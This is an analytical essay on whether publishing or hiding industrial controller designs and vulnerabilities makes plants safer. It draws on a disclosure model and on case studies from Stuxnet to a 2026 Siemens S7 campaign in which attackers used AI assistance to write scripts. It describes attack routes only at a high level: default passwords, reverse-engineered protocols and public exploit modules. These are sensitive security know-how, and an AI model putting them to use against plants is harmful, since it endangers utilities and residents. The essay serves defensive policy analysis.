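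Park and Park prove similar results for many hackers with varying skills and motives. A hacker who finds a vulnerability is more likely to be malicious if the system is closed. Their proof that closed systems are also worse overall assumes enough hackers that at least one almost certainly examines each system. If five hackers on average examine each system, the chance that nobody examines a given one is about 0.67 per cent.

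Park and Park also estimated how many hackers two systems need in total before the overall result holds. With typical gains of 2 for bad hackers and 1.5 for good ones, a cost of 1, and at most a twofold difference in weight between hackers, 16 are enough. The estimates range from 6, under the most favourable conditions, to 4,303, when good and bad hackers have almost the same motives and the cost is high. Park and Park call these figures conservative, and the real requirement may be much lower.

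### An expensive controller that is rarely patched

The first assumption to test is that at least some good hackers, however few, can examine an open system without effort. If examining it takes every hacker even a little effort, Park and Park's proof fails, because crowding eventually leaves only the most motivated hackers in any system, open or closed. They think open systems would still do better for realistic numbers of hackers.

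Reading a published protocol is free, but finding faults in a controller usually means getting hold of one. Suppose that, because of the hardware, publishing everything only lowers the cost of examining the controller from 2 to 1.5. A good hacker who gains 1 stays away in both cases. Publication then brings in no good hackers, saves each bad one 0.5, and leaves the chance that a bad hacker wins at 36 per cent.

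Some good hackers have cheap access. Plant engineers may come across a fault in a controller they already own, and Park and Park give accidental discovery as an example of examination at no cost. Wetzels and colleagues got the products they studied from the plants of a security company's customers. The assumption therefore probably holds for a few people, whereas anyone with a laptop can examine open-source software.

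The assumption that reports lead to fixes is more doubtful. Park and Park count a system as more secure when a good hacker is more likely to find the first vulnerability, and leave out what happens afterwards. In the example, good hackers report faults in 80 of every 100 open systems, and bad hackers find one first in the other 20. Suppose that attackers use every reported fault that a plant leaves unprotected. The closed systems suffer 36 attacks per 100, and the open ones suffer fewer only if plants act on more than 64 of the 80 reports, or four in five. The slow spread of the VxWorks patches suggests that plants would fall well short of that.

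Attackers may ignore most reported faults, though. If they used fewer than one in five, the open systems would do better in this example even if no plant ever acted on a report. A plant can also respond to a report by disconnecting the controller instead of patching it. The case for openness depends heavily on how often attackers use published vulnerabilities in industrial equipment.

It is also doubtful that many people are looking for weaknesses. If an average of one hacker examines each controller, the chance that nobody examines a given one is 37 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent if the average is five. According to Armis, few researchers had studied even VxWorks, and a controller that only a few plants use may attract fewer still. Secrecy can then protect a system because nobody gets round to examining it. That protection ends when somebody with a strong motive takes an interest.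 Wetzels and colleagues found trivial weaknesses in every product family, which suggests that such a person would not have to search for long.

Park and Park expect AI tools to bring more people into the search for vulnerabilities. They also note that human developers already struggle to keep up with automated discovery, and suggest that this strengthens their result because good hackers have less reason to report faults that nobody fixes. That may be true of who finds the first vulnerability, but a longer queue of unfixed reports also makes each good hacker's discovery less useful to the plant.

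A PLC maker can improve its odds against attackers without publishing anything. It could lend controllers to researchers it trusts, pay for reports and promise not to sue, which would make finding flaws easier for good hackers but not for most bad ones. Publishing the protocol makes it easier for everyone, so it helps a plant most when the maker also gives researchers access to the hardware and the plant can act on what they find.

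## Where have attackers on industrial plants got their knowledge?

How much publication helps attackers depends on what they can learn without it, which some people who defend plants think is not much. Lesley Carhart, who investigates intrusions into industrial networks for Dragos, argued in Duo's *The Hidden Joys of Security Through Obscurity* that few people, whether attackers or defenders, understand these systems deeply. A small number of specialised companies build the equipment, sometimes with custom software and private protocols. Somebody who wants to black out a country has to find out which devices the grid operator uses and then study each of them, which takes years and a lot of money. Carhart thought this obscurity was not ideal, but was one of the things preventing a catastrophe.

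The argument about publishing designs covers knowledge of how a product works and of how a particular plant uses it. Published investigations of the best-known attacks show, at least roughly, where the attackers got each kind of knowledge.

### Attacks built for one plant

Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, was discovered in 2010. It altered the speed of the centrifuges' motors by changing the control logic in Siemens PLCs. It was designed to do this only if the PLC controlled frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, from either of two makers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and only if the motors were running at speeds typical of enrichment.

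Stuxnet's creators needed information that no Siemens manual contains. Analysts at the security company Symantec, who took the code apart, thought the creators must have had the plant's design documents, perhaps stolen by an insider or by an earlier program, and a test installation with the same equipment. No government has officially confirmed either point. Some of what they used was public. A security magazine had described one of the unpatched Windows faults in 2009, and a fixed password in Siemens' software had been on web forums since 2008. Those helped Stuxnet to spread, but nobody could have learned from them how to damage a centrifuge.

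The Triton attack is the best test of whether keeping a protocol private protects a plant. In 2017 attackers got into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, which shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The engineering software for these controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, communicates with them through TriStation, a protocol the manufacturer had not published.

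The Triton attackers seem to have got their knowledge of Triconex controllers from the manufacturer's own software. SecurityWeek reported that the security company FireEye found marked similarities between the attackers' code and a file in that software, and concluded that they had copied parts of it. They may have stolen the software from a company that uses Triconex controllers. Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack* reports that FireEye at first supposed they had bought a controller and its software. Reid Wightman of Dragos also thought they probably needed a real controller to test their program on. They could not have learned from the software which firmware version the plant was running.

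Secrecy did hinder the attackers somewhat. FireEye's analyst thought they had not fully understood what parts of the protocol code did, and SecurityWeek suggested that this might explain the problems they ran into. The attack came to light because their program accidentally shut down the safety controllers.

But the secret was not hard for other people to obtain. Threatpost's *Understanding Triton and the Missing Final Stage of the Attack* describes how outside researchers got the same engineering software by searching the internet and asking around, and also obtained a controller. The security researcher who writes as samvartaka (2018) thought the attack would be hard to repeat even at other plants with Triconex controllers, because the attacker also has to understand the industrial process. However, a capable group could reuse Triton and skip the reverse engineering that the original attackers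 had already done.

### Protocols that anyone can read

In December 2016, attackers cut off the electricity to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Their program, which the security company ESET named Industroyer, could send commands in four documented communication standards common in the electricity industry. Devices that follow these standards are generally insecure by design. One component was meant to exploit a published vulnerability in Siemens protective relays, but Dragos later concluded that a programming mistake had kept it from working. The attackers could not get the layout of the substation from a standard, but they had been inside the grid operator's network for weeks or longer before the outage.

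Pipedream is harder to judge because nobody is known to have used it on a plant, so it is impossible to tell how much its developers knew about any one site. US agencies and security companies announced the toolkit in April 2022. It contained tools for Schneider Electric and Omron controllers and for servers that use OPC UA, a published industrial protocol. Parts of it relied on CODESYS, a software package that many manufacturers build into their controllers and whose protocol is private. The developers therefore combined public and private knowledge, but investigators have not said publicly where the private part came from.

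*Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) describes a program that reads and changes values in devices that use Modbus. Its developers built it on a Modbus library from GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Dragos, where all three analysts worked, believes that attackers used it in January 2024 against a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine. The attackers made the controllers report wrong measurements, and residents of more than 600 apartment buildings went without heating in sub-zero weather for almost two days while the company repaired the damage.

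The Modbus specification explains how to write a number into a controller but not which numbers matter in Lviv. The attackers had to know that the company used ENCO heating controllers and which values to change. They installed an older firmware version on the controllers, so they also knew, or found out, that it lacked the monitoring functions the company relied on. Graham and colleagues do not explain where the attackers learned this. The attackers may have entered the network in April 2023, nine months before the attack, which would have given them plenty of time, and they later stole login data.

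They may also have practised on other controllers. A sample of FrostyGoop's settings contained the address of an ENCO controller that was open to the internet. In Dark Reading's *Novel ICS Malware Sabotaged Water-Heating Services in Ukraine*, Graham said the attackers had probably used the program earlier on other controllers that anybody could reach without breaking into a network. If so, attackers who cannot afford a controller can experiment on exposed ones that belong to other people.

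It is still uncertain how the attackers got in. Graham and colleagues say they may have entered through a faulty router. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could not confirm that and thought the attackers might have come through industrial devices exposed to the internet.

### Passwords nobody had changed

The attackers who took over a PLC at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023 needed almost no knowledge. US agencies linked the group, which called itself CyberAv3ngers, to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It chose Unitronics PLCs because they were made in Israel. According to the agencies, the devices were reachable from the internet and had either a default password or none. The agencies eventually counted at least 75 of these devices that the group had broken into, including at least 34 at American water and wastewater sites.

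Device manuals commonly give the default password. Under Kerckhoffs's distinction between a system's design and its key, a password that every customer receives is part of the design, so a PLC that still uses it has no key. This is a better description than saying that the manufacturer published what the attackers needed.

Attacks in Poland two years later also relied mainly on default passwords. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams. The attackers disabled equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The farms kept generating electricity, but the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control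 them.

Most of the farms had Hitachi controllers that still accepted the factory login. Others had controllers from the Polish maker Mikronika, which also accepted default logins. At every farm, the serial device servers, which connect older equipment to the network, accepted the factory login too. Some farms had operator screens with a default password that somebody had set during installation, and the attackers used it without any sign of guessing. On screens with a different administrator password, the attackers tried to break it, failed, and did not damage the screen.

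They had also studied at least one product somewhere else. They loaded corrupted firmware into the Hitachi controllers, and CERT Polska thinks they obtained it elsewhere because it was labelled as a version that none of the farms had. Some of the controllers could have checked the firmware's digital signature, but nobody had turned the check on. A published design would have saved the attackers little work here.

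The attackers reached these devices through remote-access equipment that required only a password. CERT Polska could not establish how they got the logins, because the attackers wiped the equipment afterwards. It noted that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may give access to many of them.

The attackers treated the large heat and power plant differently. Intruders, possibly the same ones, had been in its network since the spring of 2025, looking especially at machines whose names contained "scada", the usual abbreviation for a plant's supervisory control system. The attackers searched the victims' cloud accounts for emails and files about control systems and the modernisation of industrial networks. Security software stopped their attempt to destroy the plant's data.

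### A week inside the second plant

A smaller Polish heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, came under attack the same morning. CERT Polska first described the attack in August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers had got from a wind farm into a private mobile data network that the distribution company ran for its equipment. There they found a controller belonging to the heat plant that still had its default login, and used it to get into the plant's industrial network.

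They then spent 18 to 25 December finding out what was there, looking for devices that used Modbus and S7, the protocol of Siemens controllers. On 25 December they connected to three Siemens PLCs, and on 29 December they stopped PLCs at the plant and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but operators recovered quickly enough that customers did not lose heat or electricity.

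Even after a week, the attackers' knowledge of the plant was incomplete. They tried to reach some Schneider Electric motor drives through the wrong network port and failed, which CERT Polska attributed to incomplete reconnaissance. But in one part of the network they began their search at the address of the supervisory control system, which suggests that they already knew where it was.

The attackers learned about this plant mostly from its own network, without needing a published diagram. Because the diagram was secret, they probably had to spend part of that week probing, which gave defenders more time to notice them. Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote attributed this benefit to secrecy, but in this case nobody intervened in time.

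### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that unidentified attackers were preparing to attack Siemens S7 controllers in American factories, water systems, power facilities and other sites. According to the warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), the attackers had put almost everything together from public sources.

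The agencies list what the attackers relied on:

- Internet scanning services such as Censys and ZoomEye, which keep searchable records of devices connected to the internet. The attackers used them to find exposed controllers.
- Public information about known vulnerabilities, along with controllers that had default or weak logins.
- snap7, an open-source library that lets a program read and change data in S7 controllers. Engineers use it for legitimate monitoring.
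- AI assistance in writing scripts that combine these, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools.

Siemens has not published the S7 protocol, but outsiders reverse-engineered it, and snap7, a library that uses the protocol, has been free to download for years. Keeping the specification private therefore no longer protects S7 controllers from anyone who can write a short program, and AI assistance may let people who cannot program attack them too.

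The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make working attack tools. They gave no measurements, did not compare these attackers with others who had no AI, and reported no damage. They judged that the attackers were probably still doing reconnaissance and testing their tools, so it is unknown whether the scripts would work as intended inside an operating plant. In Poland, AI may have helped little. CERT Polska thought that a language model had probably written one routine in the program that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. The routine overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file would have been.

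The advisory came after at least 30 incidents at Minnesota water systems on 26 and 27 July, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). Security experts suspected Iran, but federal officials had not formally blamed it, and President Trump said he did not think Iran was involved. The advisory does not connect the incidents to the AI-written scripts.

### How far obscurity protected the plants

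| Attack | What attackers needed to know about the equipment | Was it public? | How they learned the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (found 2010) | Siemens PLCs and two makes of frequency converter | Partly | Probably stolen plant documents and a test installation |
| Industroyer (2016) | Four industrial communication standards | Yes | Weeks or longer inside the network |
| Triton (2017) | The TriStation protocol and the controller's firmware | No | Manufacturer's software, copied and reverse engineered; probably a controller of their own |
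| Pipedream (2022) | Schneider Electric and Omron controllers, OPC UA, CODESYS | Partly | Unknown, with no known victim |
| Unitronics PLCs (2023) | Default password, if there was one | Yes | They needed little else |
| FrostyGoop (2024) | Modbus, plus the settings and firmware of one heating controller | Modbus was; the rest is unclear | Possibly nine months inside the network |
| Polish wind and solar farms (2025) | Default logins, firmware for one controller | Probably in part | Unknown, possibly passwords reused between sites |
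| Second Polish heat plant (2025) | A default login and the S7 protocol | S7 only through reverse engineering | A week inside the network |
| Siemens S7 campaign (2026) | S7 protocol, known vulnerabilities, default logins | Yes, S7 through an open-source library | Internet scanning services |

Carhart's argument holds best for attackers who want a particular physical effect. Only the Stuxnet attackers are known to have wrecked the machinery that the controllers ran, and they appear to have needed stolen documents and a copy of the equipment. The Triton attackers had the resources to work out a proprietary protocol but still revealed their presence.

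Obscurity protects less well against attackers who merely want something to stop. The Polish attackers didn't need to understand how a steam turbine works to stop the PLCs that ran it, and the Unitronics attackers didn't need to know anything about pumping water. Carhart partly expected this, remarking that attackers are lazy and will prefer exploiting an outdated remote-access system to an elaborate attack on a device. Obscurity therefore keeps the worst outcomes rare but does little to prevent the common ones.

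Triton is the only case in which a private protocol clearly hindered the attackers, and it did not stop them. In the other cases, attackers used public standards, a factory-default login, or a protocol that outsiders had already decoded. These cases suggest that publishing the PLC maker's protocol would save a well-funded group a modest amount of work. Publication might matter more to people who have an AI model to write the program and lack only the specification.

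Keeping plant-specific knowledge secret is a better protection, but it depends on keeping intruders out. The intruders in Lviv and at the second Polish plant had time to learn each site from the inside. Withholding a network diagram from the public protects a utility very little if a reachable device still has a default login.

### What public maps and data add

Governments have also worried that public documents might supply the plant-specific knowledge. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies removed many maps, images and databases from their websites. Two federal agencies then asked the research organisation RAND how much this information would help someone planning an attack. In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) imagined a range of attacks on critical sites, worked out what information an attacker would need for each,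 and then looked for that information.

The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and identified 465 programmes and offices that published geographic information. From these, they picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain something sensitive about critical sites. They also searched more than 2,000 other websites and sampled over 300 alternative sources, such as companies, universities and state governments.

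| Finding | Share of the 629 datasets | Number of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful to an attacker | Fewer than 6% | At most 37 |
| Useful and not readily available elsewhere | Fewer than 1% | At most 6 |
| Indispensable to an attack | None | 0 |

The agencies had already withdrawn the few datasets that were both useful and unique. The researchers chose datasets that looked suspicious, so useful and unique ones presumably made up an even smaller share of all federal data.

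They explained the result by distinguishing between choosing a target and planning an attack. There is plenty of public information about where sites are. Planning an attack requires current details of a site's interior, weak points and security. Little of this is public, so attackers are more likely to get it by watching the site, reading engineering textbooks or talking to people who know that type of plant. Attackers can also change the target or the method to suit what they know. The Unitronics group did something similar when it targeted any PLC of the right make that it could reach.

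The RAND study dealt with geographic information, and mainly with physical attacks, so it did not test whether a published network diagram or list of set points would help somebody attack a control system. *Mapping the Risks*, the full report, also excludes sensitive information that somebody could create by combining several harmless sources.

The test of uniqueness also has a weakness, because some of the non-federal sources had taken their data from federal ones. If an agency publishes a map and a company copies it, neither copy is unique, so the test gives the agency no reason to withhold the map, even though attackers can find it in two places because the agency published it. Shevlane and Dafoe objected to the same kind of reasoning among researchers who expect somebody else to publish.

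### Attacks that nobody has found

The table includes only attacks that somebody discovered, recognised as attacks and described publicly. Triton was discovered because its developers made a mistake. Dragos found FrostyGoop among suspicious files and at first thought, with low confidence, that it was for testing. The company changed its view after Ukraine's security service told it about the attack in Lviv.

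The attack on the second Polish plant nearly went unrecognised. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the operators assumed one of them had made an error and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. By then, the operators had reset the PLCs to get the plant running again, which erased the logs.

The attackers in the table are probably clumsier than attackers in general, because the table omits those who knew a plant well enough to leave no trace or to make the damage look like an accident. It may also overstate the share of destructive attacks, since a group that breaks in and waits is easier to miss than one that turns off the heating.

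The table also leaves out people who gave up. If somebody wanted to attack a water works but could not make sense of its equipment and lost interest, there was no incident to investigate. Carhart's argument is mainly about these people, and a list of attacks that went ahead can't show how many there are. Obscurity may turn away most would-be attackers, in which case the table records only the exceptions.

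Investigators can recognise copied code or find signs that somebody stole files, but they can rarely tell whether an attacker downloaded a manual beforehand. Published documents could therefore play a larger role than incident reports suggest. Because the stoppage at the second plant was misread, CERT Polska recommends that operators report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks.

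## Did publishing controller vulnerabilities make plants safer?

Controller makers and some of the plants that own the equipment also read published research. Several researchers have published weaknesses hoping to push both to act. The three best-known attempts, in 2011, 2012 and 2022, differed mainly in how much information the researchers withheld.

### A talk that did not take place

Dillon Beresford of NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, and Brian Meixell, an independent researcher, were due to speak about weaknesses in Siemens PLCs at a Dallas conference on 18 May 2011, according to eWeek's *Siemens, DHS Ask Researcher to Cancel SCADA Vulnerabilities Talk* (2011). Beresford withdrew the talk, which included exploit code, at the last minute after discussions with Siemens and ICS-CERT, the US Department of Homeland Security team that then dealt with faults in industrial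 equipment. His reason was a possible risk to human life, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Decide Not To Give SCADA Vulnerability Talk* (2011).

Another speaker tweeted that the department had banned the talk, but NSS Labs denied it. Its chief executive said that Beresford himself had decided to cancel, partly because the protective measure Siemens proposed had failed, according to a CNET report copied to a mailing list (Infowarrior, *SCADA hack talk canceled after U.S., Siemens request*).

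Siemens objected that Beresford had worked under "special laboratory conditions" with unlimited access to the protocols, according to *Security expert blasts Siemens for downplaying SCADA threat* (2011), The Kurzweil Library's summary of a Computerworld story. Beresford thought the company was playing down the flaws. The objection has some merit if it means that an intruder must first get into a plant's network. Otherwise it fails because, as Aitel told Swire, attackers can buy a controller and set up their own laboratory.

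Dale Peterson, who founded the control-system security consultancy Digital Bond, criticised both sides. In *SCADA Security Vulnerability* (2011), a blog post from the day after the cancellation, he wrote that he found it hard to believe that Beresford had only just realised how serious his discoveries were. Three weeks later, Peterson (2011) argued that the intervention had backfired by turning a small or moderate story into a famous one. Beresford would now present his work in detail at Black Hat, a large security conference, to many people who knew nothing about PLCs. Peterson was not sure this was bad, since he thought the field might need more skilled people, whatever their motives.

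He also complained that ICS-CERT had sent its bulletin on the flaws only to people who had signed up and made certain promises. A utility that had not signed up, like any attacker, knew only what the newspapers had printed.

Beresford presented several vulnerabilities in Siemens S7 controllers that summer, while coordinating with Siemens and the government, according to the ICS-CERT (2011) newsletter for July and August. The silence therefore lasted about three months. That may have given Siemens time to prepare, but it did not end the problem for plants. In August 2026 attackers were still looking for S7 controllers with default or weak logins. Plants can change those logins without waiting for Siemens.

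### Exploits for everybody

Digital Bond took the opposite course with Project Basecamp, coordinating with neither the makers nor ICS-CERT. On 19 January 2012, at Digital Bond's S4 conference in Miami, six researchers from the company and the security firm Rapid7 presented weaknesses in six widely used PLCs, SecurityWeek reported. CISA's alert, *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, lists GE, Koyo, Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Schweitzer among the makers affected.

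The team also released exploits. Rapid7 maintains Metasploit, a free program that packages exploits as ready-made modules. Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012) announced a module for a GE controller and plans for others aimed at Rockwell, Schneider and Koyo. More tools came out in February. Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Updates Three S4 Alerts* (2012) noted that ICS-CERT had to update three of its alerts as a result. One tool used a protocol found in products from Rockwell and many other makers, so ICS-CERT (2012) had to widen a warning about one company's controller.

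In April, Digital Bond released three more modules. One replaced the control logic in a Schneider Modicon PLC, much as Stuxnet had done with Siemens PLCs. CISA (2012) found no authentication between Schneider's engineering software and the PLC, so the module had no protection to bypass.

In its press release, *Project Basecamp Releases New Metasploit Exploit Modules* (Dark Reading, 2012), Digital Bond said that executives would now see beyond doubt how fragile the devices were. The team also hoped for a "Firesheep moment". Firesheep, a 2010 browser add-on, let people take over the web accounts of strangers on the same wireless network, and it helped persuade large websites to encrypt their connections.

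Ten years later, SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* concluded that the plan had not worked. The comparison was optimistic from the start, because a PLC maker cannot fix its customers' equipment centrally, the way a website's owner can fix a site.

Schneider only partly fixed the weaknesses in its Modicon controllers. *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, June 2023) traces the later history of the protocol that Schneider's software uses to program them. Schneider first added a password that only the software checked, so an intruder could skip it by talking to the controller directly. After several versions, it moved the check into the controller. But the proof attached to later commands did not depend on the password, so an intruder who could watch the network could still forge it and get round the protection.

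Forescout's researchers thought that industry standards, including secure versions of several protocols, had greatly improved how companies run security programmes and design whole plants but had improved individual products less, according to Industrial Cyber's *Vedere Labs identifies OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities caused by insecure-by-design practices across OT environments*. It is hard to credit Basecamp with much of this improvement, because Stuxnet had alarmed the industry only two years before Basecamp.

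### Naming the weaknesses without the exploits

The study by Wetzels and colleagues came out of Forescout's research project OT:ICEFALL. In June 2022 Forescout announced 56 vulnerabilities in products from ten makers, including Siemens, Honeywell, Emerson and Omron. Of these vulnerabilities, 38 per cent could expose login details, 21 per cent let an intruder manipulate firmware and 14 per cent let an intruder run code on the device. By the end of the project, the total had reached 61 vulnerabilities in more than 100 models from 13 makers, according to Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL*.

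Forescout reported the vulnerabilities through the government's disclosure process, and CISA (2022) issued matching advisories with basic protective measures. Tenable explained that Forescout published no exploits and withheld the technical details of individual vulnerabilities because many devices would stay unpatched for a long time.

Makers responded unevenly. Emerson rejected some of the findings. Schneider asked Forescout to withhold details of a weakness in its power meters, which sent user names and passwords unencrypted. By the time Forescout published them in June 2023, Schneider had added an encrypted version of the protocol. Wetzels and Hassanien called that a move towards secure design, although Schneider had left the new version off by default.

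Siemens no longer makes the weakest login method the default in its WinCC OA supervisory software. But customers who want staff to use one login for several systems are still steered towards that method.

Some fixes were incomplete, and others were made quietly. According to Wetzels and Hassanien, incomplete patches for several issues led people to discover new vulnerabilities. They also mention a flaw in a software package used in WAGO controllers that researchers reported in 2020, although the package's maker had quietly fixed it in 2017. A plant that postponed the 2017 update could not have known that it was also postponing a security fix.

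Forescout sells network monitoring, which it recommended alongside the announcement, so it has a reason to emphasise problems that patches cannot solve. Its specific findings are easier to trust than its general conclusions because the makers and CISA could check the findings.

### When there is no mistake to correct

A manufacturer can fix a programming error such as the VxWorks fault without changing what the device does. The PLC still accepts the same messages, so the operator's screen needs no changes. A patch may take years to reach a pumping station, but it removes the fault once installed.

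If the PLC is insecure by design, the maker has to change the message format so that the PLC can verify where each command came from. The PLC, the operator's screen, the engineering workstation and any other software that communicates with the PLC must change to match. Somebody also has to distribute keys or certificates and replace them when they expire. For full protection, Schneider's meters need a certificate that the plant installs itself and new software at the other end. Bolshev, Larsen and colleagues observed in *A Rising Tide* (2016) that makers had become good at fixing programming errors, but that many had minimal experience with design flaws.

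Insecure design also makes many programming errors less important. Peterson wrote in 2013 that most industrial vulnerabilities "matter little" for this reason. If an intruder can stop the pumps with an ordinary command, patching an obscure fault in the same PLC does little to limit the intruder. Daniel dos Santos, who worked on the study by Wetzels and colleagues, told SecurityWeek that most industrial malware, including Industroyer and Triton, had relied on weak design.

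Publishing a design weakness therefore gives attackers less than publishing a programming error does, because the manual often contains the same information. Defenders don't get a patch, but they can learn which protections don't work. For example, a utility's engineering software may ask for a password before it changes the control logic, and the engineers may reasonably think the password protects the PLC. If a researcher reports that only the software checks the password, the engineers know to put the PLC behind a device that accepts connections only from the engineering workstation, and to raise an alarm if the logic changes when nobody is doing maintenance.

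That is a reason to publish a good description, but a much weaker reason to publish an exploit, because an engineer can isolate a PLC without an exploit. Exploits can help convince a doubtful manager or test a monitoring product, but publishing them also gives a working tool to people who could not have made one from the description.

### Counting exploits, and attacks that used them

The security companies that count industrial exploits sell protection against them, and each counts differently.

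| Count | What it includes | Size | Known use in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireEye, 2016 | Industrial vulnerabilities disclosed since 2000 | Nearly 1,600 | 5 |
| FireEye, 2020 | Vulnerabilities covered by ready-made exploit modules, free or paid | More than 500 | Not given |
| Dragos, 2021 | Vulnerabilities published from 2010 to April 2021 that have free public exploits | More than 400, with nearly 600 exploits | 54 |

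FireEye (2016) attributed all five known cases to hackers working for governments. Two were in Stuxnet, and a Russia-linked group had used the other three, as SecurityWeek reported.

For the 2020 count, FireEye's Mandiant division also tracked nearly 100 separate tools, more than a quarter of them for finding industrial devices on a network. FireEye called 71 per cent of the vulnerabilities covered by modules "potential zero-days". In SecurityWeek's *Public ICS Hacking Tools Make It Easier to Launch Attacks*, a FireEye manager explained that the company used this label only because it did not have enough information to match them to a catalogue number. A plant still cannot easily find out whether anyone has an exploit for its equipment.

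Most of the modules were for two commercial products, Core Impact and Canvas, which is made by Aitel's company, Immunity. Metasploit had the fewest, but FireEye thought its modules might be the most dangerous because Metasploit is free, according to Help Net Security's *Widely available ICS attack tools lower the barrier for attackers* (2020). FireEye argued generally that the people who write such tools already have the expertise, and that the tools let others manage with less.

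The third count, *Examining ICS/OT Exploits* (Baines, 2021), is by a Dragos analyst and leaves out paid products and anything found only on the dark web. But a clear written description could count as an exploit if it let a low-skilled attacker get past a protection quickly, and Baines included remote-access products and some Windows faults because plants use them. Differences in definition therefore explain part of the rise from 5 known cases to 54. Most of the 54 were in systems that run a whole site or connect it to other networks, and few were in controllers. Baines thought that almost 30 per cent of the public exploits were potentially useless in a plant, for example because a victim would have to click on a link.

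Baines puts the share that attackers had used at just under 10 per cent. That fits 54 of nearly 600 exploits, but he describes the 54 as vulnerabilities, and 54 of a little over 400 vulnerabilities would be about 13 per cent. He regards the figure as a minimum because few plants can see what happens on their control networks.

In the two-hacker example from Park and Park's model, open systems did better as long as attackers used fewer than one in five reported faults. Dragos's 13 per cent is below that, but the share would reach one in five if Dragos had missed only about 26 cases. The margin is probably wider for vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed without an exploit, since Dragos was tracking more than 3,000 industrial vulnerabilities in all. However, the 54 cases exclude any vulnerabilities that attackers used without a public exploit. The comparison is crude, because one vulnerability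 can affect many plants and the numbers in the example were invented. Still, it suggests that publishing a description is much safer than publishing an exploit.

Researchers seem to have become more reluctant to publish exploits. In 2011, 38 per cent of newly published industrial vulnerabilities had a public exploit, largely because one researcher, Luigi Auriemma, wrote nearly 40 exploits. The share was 12 per cent in 2013, 18 per cent in 2019 and 8 per cent in 2020. Baines suggested that more researchers were selling their findings to the Zero Day Initiative, which pays for vulnerabilities and restricts what the finder may publish. He saw this as good for defenders in some ways but bad in others, because security companies use public exploits to improve their products.

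Figures since then mostly describe vulnerabilities and exposed devices. ITPro's *ICS and OT vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2021* (2022) reports that Dragos counted 1,703 industrial vulnerabilities in 2021, more than twice as many as in 2020, and that a quarter had no patch. FireEye found a similar share in 2015, when more than 100 of about 400 vulnerabilities were unpatched at disclosure. The share of 2025 advisories without any remedy was also similar. The three measures are not identical, but they provide no evidence that a decade of publication made vendors quicker to have a remedy ready.

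Advisories can also be wrong. Dragos' *2023 Year in Review* found incorrect data in 31 per cent of those it analysed, which matters a good deal if the main benefit of publication is knowledge.

### Peterson's case and the objections

Digital Bond made the general case for publishing on its blog after another researcher joked that the company's articles on control systems armed attackers. It replied that attackers and defenders use the same techniques and tools, so nobody can teach one group without teaching the other. It thought attackers would learn to apply the tools to control systems anyway, and that defenders had to learn faster and spread protections faster than attackers could exploit the weaknesses.

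The claim that attackers will learn anyway holds up fairly well. Forescout's team needed between one day and two person-weeks to work out a single proprietary protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system with several. Dos Santos pointed out that criminals can buy the equipment second-hand on eBay. Those times are for professionals, however, and the would-be attackers who Carhart says give up would need longer. The argument also requires protections to spread faster than attacks, which hasn't happened in most plants.

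Investigators have not reported the attacks that controller makers feared published exploits would cause. Nobody has reported that attackers used a Basecamp module in the best-documented cases since 2012, and Industroyer's attempt to use a published vulnerability failed. This is weak evidence that the modules were harmless, because someone may have used one on a small plant that never investigated, but it is better evidence that they were not decisive.

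After ICEFALL, Industrial Cyber's *OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities raise few eyebrows, though OT cybersecurity defenses must be bolstered* reported other objections. The article quotes a consultant and executives from two security companies, but no equipment makers or plant owners. The consultant, Marco Ayala, said that the vast majority of the industry already knew about these weaknesses, and that "slow to adapt" would be a fairer description than "insecure by design". Richard Robinson of Cynalytica said that engineers had designed most of the products for isolated sites before the internet, when adding encryption would usually have interfered with the process.

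Robinson's history explains the old designs, but according to SecurityWeek, manufacturers were still making many of them in 2022. Ayala's objection that everybody already knew is harder to dismiss. If everybody did know, defenders learned little from ICEFALL, but attackers can't have learned much either. People in the industry knew that such devices were weak in general, but buyers of products with a security certificate had some reason to think theirs were exceptions.

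None of the three projects measured whether plants had fewer incidents afterwards. The closest evidence is whether owners took the easiest precaution, keeping controllers off the internet. In 2022 Forescout found more than 5,000 ICEFALL-affected devices online. In February 2025 Dragos reported more than 46,000 industrial devices reachable online through Modbus, a protocol publicly known for decades to lack any check on the sender. Some of those may be harmless or decoys set up by researchers, and the total might have been larger without the publicity. But thousands of owners had either not heard the advice or not acted on it, and publishing another exploit for the same equipment would be unlikely to change that.

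## What happened when secret designs became known?

A maker that chooses not to publish a design has to keep it secret for as long as customers use the product. Forescout's team decoded the private industrial protocols in days or weeks, but those cases are weak evidence on whether a design can be kept secret that long, because the manufacturers had done little to hide them. Other designers did more, using non-disclosure agreements, protected chips and hidden keys.

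### A cipher in a billion cards
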